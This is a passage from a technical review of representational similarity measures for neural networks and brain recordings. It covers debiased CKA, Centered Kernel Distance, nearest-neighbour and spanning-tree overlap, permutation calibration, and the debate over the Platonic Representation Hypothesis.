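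How large σ must be for Gaussian CKA to approximate linear CKA depends on what Alvarez calls eccentricity, the ratio of the largest distance in a layer to the median distance. With σ in units of the median distance, the two differ by at most a constant times (eccentricity/σ)², provided σ is at least half the eccentricity. In high-dimensional data with little contrast between distances, the eccentricity is close to 1, so a σ of a few median distances gives nearly the same result as linear CKA. Outliers and separated clusters raise the eccentricity and widen the range of σ over which the two differ. Alvarez (2026) later showed in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that the whole geometry defined by the kernel approaches a rescaled copy of the original distances as σ grows, which explains why Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA.

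A bandwidth set to the same fraction of the median can therefore measure different things in different layers. In a layer with a high effective dimension, it may give either a near-identity matrix or essentially linear CKA, with little in between, while in a layer with more contrast it can pick out local neighborhoods. Trained layers often have enough contrast for narrow bandwidths to be useful, but narrow bandwidths need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 still varied slightly more between subsets of 30,000 images than linear CKA did between subsets of 10,000.

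## Corrected estimators of CKA and related distances

The CKA of two unrelated layers is above zero because the calculation also compares each input with itself. The i-th diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the squared length of input i's activation vector, which is positive in any layer. If the layers are unrelated and we multiply their Gram matrices K and L entry by entry and sum the products, the off-diagonal products have both signs and largely cancel, but the diagonal products are all positive and accumulate.

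For two unrelated Gaussian layers of 8,192 neurons with unit variance and 1,024 inputs, every diagonal entry of each Gram matrix is about 8,192. The diagonal therefore adds 1,024 × 8,192², or about 69 billion, to the sum of entrywise products, while the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. Comparing a layer with itself gives the same 69 billion from the diagonal and another 8.6 billion from the off-diagonal entries, which are now squared and cannot cancel. The chance level of raw CKA for these layers is therefore 69 / (69 + 8.6), or about 0.89.

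### The unbiased estimator

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived an estimator of HSIC that leaves the diagonal out. They start from the fact that HSIC combines three averages:

- The first is the average of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over pairs of different inputs. It is large if inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.
- The second is the average of KᵢⱼLₖₘ over sets of four different inputs, which is the product of the two layers' average similarities.
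- The third is the average of KᵢⱼLᵢₖ over sets of three different inputs. It is large if the same inputs tend to resemble all the others in both layers.

HSIC is the first average plus the second minus twice the third. The second and third averages replace the centering step. Without them, two unrelated layers with large mean activations would appear related, because every pair of inputs would be similar in both. The inputs in each product are all different, so they are independent draws and each average has the correct expected value.

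Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of n ones. The estimator is then

HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term adds up the products over all pairs. The second multiplies the total of all entries in K̃ by the total in L̃. The third multiplies each input's row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃ and adds up the results. The second and third sums still contain some products in which an input occurs too often, and subtracting these produces the factors n − 2 and n − 3.

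Murphy and colleagues report that Kornblith and colleagues added this correction to CKA in an updated version of their paper, using an equivalent form that Székely and Rizzo published in 2014. This form takes each off-diagonal entry of K̃, subtracts its row sum and column sum, each divided by n − 2, and adds the sum of all entries divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting matrices, so it can be negative, unlike raw CKA.

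Because the rows of these tables sum to zero, debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the inputs, for any data and any widths. Its spread around zero also hardly depends on width. For unrelated layers, the standard deviation is about √2/n for any spectrum, provided there are enough inputs to estimate the denominator well. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.0014.

A simpler correction, the modified RV coefficient (RV2), only deletes the diagonal. Centering the data first mixes a little of every other input into each row, which leaves a small bias. For two unrelated layers with equal variances, this bias is about d/n², or 0.008 at width 8,192 with 1,024 inputs.

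Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matches CKA after permutation calibration. This is expected because both methods remove the diagonal's contribution, debiasing by formula and calibration by shuffling.

### Why the ratio is still biased

Debiased CKA is still biased because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. If a denominator with a true value of 1 is estimated as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, its average is correct, but the average of its reciprocal is 1.33 instead of 1. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) derives the resulting bias in CKA from the variances and covariances of the three estimates. When all of a layer's neurons are recorded, this bias shrinks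 in proportion to 1/n.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can remove this bias completely. In their example, every neuron in one system follows the same response pattern. In the second system, each neuron follows that pattern with probability p and otherwise follows another pattern, uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

In a recording of d neurons from the second system, the number that follow the first pattern has a binomial distribution and contains all the recording's information about p. The expected value of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in p of degree at most d. CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator's expected value can equal it over any interval of p. The same argument applies to sampling inputs rather than neurons, with p as the share of inputs of one type.

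The remaining bias seems to matter little in practice. Chun and colleagues removed most of it by averaging the HSIC estimates over many samples before dividing, and their results hardly changed unless they had recorded very few neurons.

### Tests on random matrices and brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA and RV2 stayed at zero as the width of random matrices increased, unlike raw CKA.

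Murphy and colleagues took their brain data from THINGS, a public collection of object photographs and recorded responses to them. The functional MRI data came from three people and 720 images, and covered 12 visual regions of 60 to 1,104 voxels each, the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data came from three people, 1,854 images and 39 sensors at the back of the head. They compared both datasets with the layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S, two convolutional networks trained to classify images. They ran each comparison with the recordings in the true order, with the recordings shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

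Raw CKA was high even for the random numbers. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. With the images in their true order, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and still zero for MEG. Under debiased CKA, early visual regions matched early layers best and later regions matched later layers, a pattern known from previous research that raw CKA had obscured. Shuffling a growing share of the images gradually lowered the score for the primary visual cortex but did not change it for a region where debiased CKA had found no match.

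Shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers under raw CKA, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that this is because raw CKA responds to some general structure of brain activity. The chance-level formula offers a simpler explanation. Neighboring voxels are correlated, so a recording has a lower effective dimension than a same-sized matrix of random numbers, and therefore a lower chance level.

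They also suspect that using only 720 images made the positive scores small. But debiased CKA does not systematically fall with fewer inputs, and with 720 images its standard deviation under chance is only about 0.002. Noise in the recordings is a more likely cause, since it adds variance that the network does not share. Another possible cause is that a recording covers only a small part of the brain's activity.

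### Sampling units as well as inputs

A layer's HSIC with itself averages the squared covariance over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. In a population of millions, these self-pairs are a negligible share, but in a recording of 100 neurons they make up one pair in 100. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with other neurons. The self-pairs therefore inflate the denominator of CKA but not the numerator, which only pairs neurons from different systems.

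Debiased CKA corrects for the sampling of inputs but not for this. Chun and colleagues show that, if all neurons have the same variance, its average is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_A − 1)/d_A)(1 + (γ_B − 1)/d_B)],

where γ_A and γ_B are the effective dimensions of the two full populations, and d_A and d_B are the numbers of recorded neurons. The table applies this to two populations with a true CKA of 1, each recorded through a separate sample of the same size.

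| Effective dimension | 50 neurons each | 500 neurons each | 5,000 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

More inputs would not change these values. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* finds that a small sample of neurons also lowers CCA and proposes a denoising method to recover the similarity of the full populations.

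Debiased CKA stayed at zero at every width for the random matrices because their true CKA was zero, and multiplying zero by a factor that depends on width still gives zero. As Chun and colleagues point out, Murphy and colleagues were wrong to infer from this that debiased CKA is insensitive to the number of neurons in general.

The correction Chun and colleagues propose also leaves out every product that uses the same neuron twice. They tested it on recordings from the visual areas V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each. First they split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two groups, between which the true CKA is 1 on average. The new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while raw and debiased CKA were far too low. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave a CKA of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

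Relative to the similarity between the two animals, the artificial networks matched V1, V4 and IT about equally well. The best-matching network layers scored lower for IT than for V1, but the similarity between the animals fell by a similar factor, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the networks are poorer models of IT. This comparison would be unreliable with the uncorrected estimators, because the number of electrodes affected them much more in V4 and IT than in V1.

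### Layers that can be read whole

All the neurons in a language model's layer can be recorded, so each neuron's variance belongs in the layer's HSIC with itself, and debiased CKA estimates the right quantity. Correcting for sampled units would instead estimate CKA for an imaginary, much larger layer from which the actual neurons had been drawn at random.

The unit-corrected estimator can go wrong when columns are independent, as simulations by Gröger and colleagues show. It stayed near its maximum at every width for related pairs, far above both debiased and calibrated CKA, and fluctuated widely around zero for unrelated pairs. When columns are independent, almost all of a layer's HSIC with itself comes from the self-pairs. Removing them leaves a denominator close to zero, which probably explains the fluctuations.

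The correction is useful for artificial networks when a researcher saves only some of a layer's neurons, for instance to reduce storage, but wants to draw conclusions about the whole layer.

The formula of Chun and colleagues also matters for claims that larger models converge. Suppose that networks of every width drew their neurons at random from the same population, with an effective dimension of 1,000. According to the table, two layers of 500 neurons would have a debiased CKA of 0.33 and two layers of 5,000 neurons would have 0.83. The wider layers really are more alike, so the increase is not an estimation error, but it occurs only because they sample the same population more thoroughly. Trained neurons are not independent draws, so we can't use the formula to predict the trend in real models. Still, a rise in debiased CKA with width does not by itself show that larger networks learn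 more similar features.

### Centered Kernel Distance

If the problem is the ratio, one solution is a score without one. Xiong and colleagues divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons and define the squared Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) as

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 · HSIC(X, Y).

This distance is the average squared difference between the two centered Gram matrices over pairs of inputs. It expands into a squared term for each matrix and a cross term. Each term has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. When only a sample of neurons is recorded, Xiong and colleagues use the estimator of Song and colleagues for the cross term and the unit correction of Chun and colleagues for the two squared terms. When every neuron in the layer is recorded, the estimator of Song and colleagues is enough for all three terms.

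They also prove that the variance of the estimate is less than

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/n + 1/d_A + 1/d_B.

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. In the proof, the estimate is an average over small groups of different neurons and inputs. A pair of groups contributes to the variance only if the groups share a neuron or an input, and the fraction of such pairs is roughly proportional to ε. The dimension of the input space does not appear in ε, so estimating CKD on natural images need not require more inputs than on much simpler stimuli.

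With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.020, while twice as many neurons would reduce it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording about as many neurons as inputs.

The variance followed this pattern in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both on ImageNet photographs and on images from another source. It also did so in recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques. In networks with random weights and 1,000-dimensional inputs, it fell even faster than the bound requires. The variance of CKA was much less regular, and its dependence on the numbers of inputs and neurons varied between settings.

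Because CKD removes the ratio, it depends on the scale of the activations. If we double all the activations in a layer, the entries of its Gram matrix become four times as large, and the squared distance between the layer and its doubled copy is 9 · HSIC(X, X), although their CKA is 1. Rescaling each layer so that its HSIC with itself equals 1 would solve this, but it would also bring back the ratio, because CKD² would then equal 2 − 2 · CKA. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the sensitivity to scale as a limitation and do not present CKD as a better measure than CKA. However, scale may also carry information. When Xiong and colleagues used small samples to rank the similarities among four networks and six brain recordings, CKD reproduced the full-data ranking better than CKA did.

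CKD is also hard to compare across widths because the distance between unrelated layers depends on their effective dimension, even when the estimates are unbiased. If all neurons have unit variance, a layer's HSIC with itself is 1 divided by its effective dimension. Two unrelated layers, each with an effective dimension of 1,000, therefore have a CKD² of 0.002. Two closely related layers, each with an effective dimension of 10 and with a CKA of 0.9 between them, have a CKD² of 0.02, so they appear farther apart than the unrelated layers.

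### A common chance level without a common ceiling

Debiased CKA has the same chance level at every width, but the correction does not change the ceiling. In the earlier example, one layer has 64 directions of equal variance and a wider layer contains an exact copy of it. The table gives the scores for three sizes of the wider layer, with 1,024 inputs.

| Directions in the wider layer | Raw CKA | Debiased CKA | Ceiling |
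|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three debiased scores are at their ceiling, the highest value possible for each pair of layers, yet they fall by almost two thirds as the layer gets wider. Raw CKA falls less steeply because its chance level partly hides the drop. A pair of layers with identical spectra could also have a debiased CKA of 0.50, but its ceiling would be 1. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare each debiased score with the ceiling for that pair.

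## Nearest-neighbor overlap: independent of width, dependent on sample size

Unlike CKA, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap has the same chance level at every width without correction, because it compares lists of inputs instead of adding up covariances. Most of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from this score.

### Definition and chance level

For each of n inputs, list the k other inputs closest to it in one layer, then do the same in the other layer. The overlap for that input is the number of inputs on both lists divided by k, and the score is the average over all n inputs. The chance level follows in three steps:

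1. Shuffle the inputs of the second layer. For any given input, the second list is now a random choice of k from the other n − 1 inputs.
2. Each of the k inputs on the first list therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second.
3. The lists share k²/(n − 1) inputs on average. Dividing by k gives

chance level = k/(n − 1).

This formula does not depend on the layers' widths or eigenvalues. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or 0.0098, which means about one shared neighbor for every ten inputs.

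Nearest-neighbor overlap does depend on the number of inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to sampling noise on small sets such as GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions). At k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 0.051 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.020 for MATH-500.

Width can still affect the scores of related layers. Suppose two Gaussian layers share 10 directions, their other directions are unrelated, and every direction has the same variance. The correlation between their squared distances is 10 divided by the width, so it is 0.5 at width 20 and 0.01 at width 1,000. At the larger width, the overlap is only slightly above chance.

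The ceiling can also differ between pairs of layers. The number of neighbor lists an input is on in both layers can't exceed the number it is on in either layer alone. If hubs in one layer leave half of the inputs on no list, and every input in the other layer is on exactly k lists, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5.

Greater width may even make models more alike. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions that stand for attributes of the input. With more dimensions, these directions can be closer to perpendicular, so the similarity of two inputs depends more on the attributes they share. They extracted such directions from 30 models and found them closer to perpendicular in wider models. An increase in overlap from this cause would be real, and a correction for chance should not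 remove it.

### What the score leaves out

The overlap depends only on which inputs are among each input's k nearest neighbors. At k = 10, swapping an input's second and seventh neighbors doesn't change it. Squaring every distance in a layer doesn't change it either, because squaring preserves their order, although this kind of distortion can lower CKA.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of larger changes that the overlap misses. In the first, the data form two distant clusters of k inputs each. Shuffling the inputs within one cluster leaves the overlap for k − 1 neighbors at 1, because each input's nearest neighbors are still the rest of its cluster. The second example has three such clusters, and moving one of them to a different side of the data also leaves the overlap at 1.

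They propose two scores that use more of the order. The triplet index is the share of triplets for which both layers agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third. The quadruplet index instead compares the distances within two separate pairs. If ties are rare, unrelated layers score 1/2 on both indices, regardless of width or the number of inputs. Without ties, a triplet index of 1 is equivalent to a neighbor overlap of 1 for every k from 1 to n − 2.

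The triplet index has a fixed chance level, but it mostly measures agreement about inputs that are far apart, so it isn't a better version of the overlap at k = 10. With 1,024 inputs, only about 2% of the triplets around an input include any of its ten nearest neighbors.

Soares and colleagues also applied the indices to three CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. Both indices rose with model size, while CKA fell between the second model, with width 512, and the third, with width 768. They attribute the fall to CKA's sensitivity to width. But greater width usually raises the chance level of raw CKA, so a larger mismatch between the image and text spectra seems a more likely cause.

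### Larger evaluation sets

The original evidence for convergence between image and language models used k = 10 and 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept these pairs as queries but searched for their neighbors in much larger collections. It compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Pairs searched | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 | Chance level, k = 10 |
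|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

The overlap stayed about the same when k grew in proportion to the collection (k = n/100). At 15 million pairs, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbors.

A falling chance level cannot explain the drop at k = 10, since correcting for chance lowers the first score only to 0.126. The overlap even rises from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree however close the neighbors are, so a score of 0.008 is not evidence of convergence. Most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that Koepke and colleagues had failed to remove.

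The overlap falls because a larger collection contains closer neighbors. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbor in the vision model might now be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbor in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. Between 1,024 and one million pairs, the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbor rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length 1, this means the distance to the nearest neighbor fell by only about 30% in each model.

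No pair of models of the same modality lost more than half of its overlap, while the image–text overlap fell about fiftyfold. For two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and for two DINOv2 models it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The image–text drop persisted when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each collection size or replaced the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words.

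Whether overlap increased with model strength also depended on k. On 1,024 pairs, stronger language models had higher overlap with DINOv2. With a million pairs, this trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange similar inputs differently. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse by this standard.

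Koepke and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between all the pairwise distances in two models. For ImageNet images and their descriptions, the correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest principal components of each model and 0.55 with all of them. Between models of the same kind, adding the weaker components lowered the correlation by at most 0.02.

One of their results fits this account less well. Within single ImageNet classes, the image–text correlation reached 77–85% of the correlation between vision models, compared with 51–58% across all images. If the models shared categories but not details, we would expect the percentage to be lower within classes.

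### A change of scale

Shi and colleagues accept that the overlap falls but argue that the scores of 0.135 and 0.008 measure agreement at different distances. They explain this with their crossing law. A boundary drawn around an input encloses its k nearest neighbors in model A. In model B, some of these neighbors are farther away and some inputs from outside the boundary are closer. Each model's neighbor list has k places, so exactly one new input replaces each neighbor that drops out.

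For any cutoff distance in model B, the number of replaced neighbors lies between the number of old neighbors beyond the cutoff and the number of outsiders within it. At one cutoff, these two numbers have the same expected value, κ, and the expected number of replaced neighbors is within √(κ/2) of κ. With k = 1,000 and κ = 800, between 780 and 820 neighbors are replaced on average, so the expected overlap is between 0.18 and 0.22. With k = 10 and κ = 8, we can only say that the expected overlap is between 0 and 0.4.

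The loss of overlap therefore depends on how many inputs cross the neighborhood boundary. When n grows and k stays at 10, the boundary moves inward, and small differences in distance between the representations become enough to move inputs across it. The boundary stays roughly where it was if k grows in proportion to n.

Shi and colleagues measured the overlap on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. At k = 10, the median overlap for image–text model pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images, n, increased. Each doubling of n reduced the overlap by about a third for these pairs and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. The overlap hardly changed for language models that differed only in their random seed. When they compared sets of different sizes at the same k/n, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other,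 while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%.

These measurements support using k/n to define the scale, but they do not test the crossing law's predictions on real models. Shi and colleagues planned such a test but dropped it because none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check.

Their reply also leaves much of Koepke and colleagues' case intact. The boundary moves inward for every pair of models, but the overlap falls much further for image–text pairs than for two vision models, so image and language models do disagree more about close neighbors. The reply does show that the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 does not measure how much the original study overstated the agreement, since each value can be correct at its own scale.

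### Spanning trees and distance-aware variants

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum spanning tree to get a score that also ignores the size of distances but describes the data as a whole. This tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. It can be built by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking a pair only if no chain of links connects it yet. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

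Its chance level is 2/n, because a tree contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links. This is about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs, again regardless of width.

Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, tree overlap generally increased with model size, even after permutation calibration. Its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge in global structure as well as in local neighborhoods.

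In their reply, Shi and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the high correlation. Every spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, because the input has no links yet when the construction reaches that pair. In 136 image–text pairs with 2,047 inputs, these nearest-neighbor links made up 84–85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the neighbor overlap at k = 1, which is the finest scale rather than a global one.

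The remaining links connect groups of inputs and contain some information about the wider arrangement. By these percentages, two models share such links about three quarters as often as they share nearest-neighbor links. The overlap in these links was above the shuffled values in 93% of the pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, as global convergence would require.

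You and colleagues also added distances to both scores. In their distance-aware variants, a shared neighbor or link counts with the weight

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. The tolerance τ determines how closely the lengths have to agree. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. Neighbor overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value at these three tolerances, and tree overlap kept almost the same shares.

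The trend with model size also weakened as the tolerance became stricter, which You and colleagues interpret as weaker convergence in distances. Noise may explain part of the weakening. An overlap of 0.135 on 1,024 inputs is about 1,400 shared neighbors. If the decline continues at the same rate down to their strictest tolerance of 0.0001, the combined weight of these neighbors falls to about 1, which is too little to rank models reliably.

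The distance-aware variants also bring back the dependence on effective dimension. When the distances within each layer are nearly equal, the two layers' distances agree even if the layers are unrelated. For two unrelated Gaussian layers and τ = 0.01, the average weight of a pair of inputs is about 0.05 at an effective dimension of 32, 0.2 at 768 and 0.5 at 8,192.

### What to fix and report

Many studies use k = 10 by convention. *CHORD* (2026), for example, uses it in all its experiments, partly because earlier studies used a similar scale. But k has a clear meaning only together with n, because the ratio k/n determines both how close the neighbors are and, almost exactly, the chance level. A comparison across models should therefore use the same inputs and the same k for every pair, and a comparison across datasets should at least match k/n. Since a trend with model size can appear at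 one ratio and vanish at another, studies should report k, n and the results for several values of k/n.

Preprocessing can matter just as much. Before searching for neighbors, Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations and scaled each vector to length 1. Shi and colleagues did the same for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a family of language models, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 between model size and overlap with vision models. When they only scaled the vectors, the correlation was −0.92. A few extreme coordinates can largely determine the cosine similarity, so capping them changes which inputs count as neighbors. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the mean vector and then normalizing consistently increased the alignment between models. A study should therefore report any capping, centering and scaling, and the distance measure.

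Repeated inputs can also lower the overlap. Koepke and colleagues started with one generated image per caption and added more, up to 12. An image's nearest neighbors were then often other images of the same caption, but the language model was given each caption only once, so a caption's nearest neighbors were different captions. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Overlap scores with the same k and n are therefore comparable only if their datasets contain similar numbers of duplicates and alternative captions.

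## Calibrating scores by shuffling inputs, and the problem of searching over layers

Debiasing uses a formula to bring the chance level of CKA to zero, and the chance level of neighbor overlap can be calculated from k and n. Most other similarity scores have no such formula. Permutation calibration works for all of them because it estimates the chance level by shuffling the inputs. Gröger and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure and used it to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Much of the dispute over their result concerns the test's search for the best-matching layers.

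### The procedure

The procedure takes two representations of the same n inputs, a score with a maximum of 1 and a significance level α, usually 0.05.

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores and the observed score from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.
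4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one, add 1 and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
5. The calibrated score is (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

Suppose the observed CKA is 0.52 and 19 shuffles give scores between 0.41 and 0.45. The threshold is the 19th-lowest of the 20 scores, which here is the highest shuffled score, 0.45. The p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the calibrated score is 0.07/0.55, or about 0.13. If the observed score were 0.44 and only one shuffled score were higher, the observed score would be the 19th-lowest and therefore the threshold. The p-value would then be 0.10 and the calibrated score 0.

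If the two layers are unrelated, the observed score is equally likely to land at any position in the list, so it exceeds the threshold in at most 5% of cases. However, the threshold lies near the top of the shuffled scores rather than at their average, so a weak but real relation can also get a calibrated score of zero.

Gröger and colleagues ran simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048. Calibrated scores stayed at zero for unrelated representations, including ones with heavy-tailed noise. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, and they recommend at least 200. Shuffling takes little computation for CKA and neighbor overlap because each shuffle only reorders an existing table. One CKA comparison with 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds on an older graphics card. CCA and Procrustes take more computation because every shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

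### When shuffling single inputs is wrong

The guarantee on false positives assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two representations are unrelated, the actual pairing of inputs is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. The assumption fails when the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, tokens from the same document or positions in the same image.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 frames, ten from each of 100 videos. Two networks place frames from the same video close together but arrange the videos in unrelated ways. Their neighbor overlap at k = 9 is 1, because in both networks every frame's nearest neighbors are the other nine frames of its video. Shuffling individual frames gives an average overlap of 9/999, or about 0.009, so the calibrated score is close to 1. If we instead shuffle whole videos, keeping their frames together, the overlap is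 still 1 after every shuffle. The high calibrated score is therefore not evidence that the networks agree on which videos are similar.

For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that either move whole groups or reorder inputs within them. Moving whole groups tests whether the networks represent the relationships between groups similarly, while reordering within groups tests whether they share any structure beyond group membership.

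### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs. If the models' representations were unrelated and the 144 scores were independent, the probability that at least one score exceeded its own 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%.

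Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the search raises the score. Two models with L_A and L_B layers have M = L_A × L_B layer pairs. They assume that the shuffled scores of every pair have the same center μ and exceed it by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²).

1. The probability that the highest of the M scores exceeds μ by t or more is at most M times as large, M · exp(−t²/2σ²).
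2. For t up to σ√(2 log M), this limit is 1 or more and gives no information. Beyond that point it falls quickly.
3. Adding up over all t, the highest score exceeds μ on average by at most σ√(2 log M) + σ/√(2 log M). For M ≥ 2, this is no more than 3σ√(log M).

The argument does not require the layer pairs to be independent. The excess also grows slowly. Going from 12 layers in each model to 48 multiplies the number of pairs by 16 but raises the limit only from 3.5σ to 4.2σ.

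The calibration can correct for the search over layers by repeating it for every shuffle. For each of the K shuffles, the researcher applies the same reordering to every layer of one model, recomputes all M scores and keeps the highest. The K maxima then replace the shuffled scores in the procedure. Neighboring layers are similar, so their shuffled scores rise and fall together when they share a reordering. Reordering each layer separately would remove this correlation and set the threshold too high.

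In synthetic models with 2 to 128 unrelated layers, the raw maximum rose with the number of layers but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the rise. You et al. adopted the same procedure for their spanning-tree scores, recomputing the maximum after every shuffle.

The number of layer pairs has much less effect in real models. Shi and colleagues compared the average maximum score after shuffling with the highest chance level of any single layer pair. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, the maximum was higher by only 0.00006 on average. Shuffled CKA scores vary little with 1,024 inputs, so nearly the same layer pairs score highest after every shuffle. The derivation assumes the same center μ for all layer pairs, but their chance levels differ widely under CKA. A search therefore mainly adds the chance level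 of the most inflated layer pair.

### Testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024, starting from the idea that images and texts record the same underlying world. In their idealized analysis, networks that learn which observations tend to occur together all arrive at the same table of similarities, up to a constant, so all distances between inputs would agree. Their main evidence is weaker than that. They measured neighbor overlap between vision and language models and found that it increased as the language models became more capable.

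Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the widest models had about 8,000 activations per input. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layer pairs. They then correlated these scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

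| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs, with four DINOv2 vision models. Tests with video models also showed a size trend in neighbor overlap but not in calibrated CKA.

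From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge toward shared local neighborhoods but not toward the same global geometry. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and neighbor overlap, but the increase in global similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

The correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but the 204 pairs share 12 language models, so they are far from 204 independent observations. With 12 independent observations, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is consistent with either no trend or a strong one.

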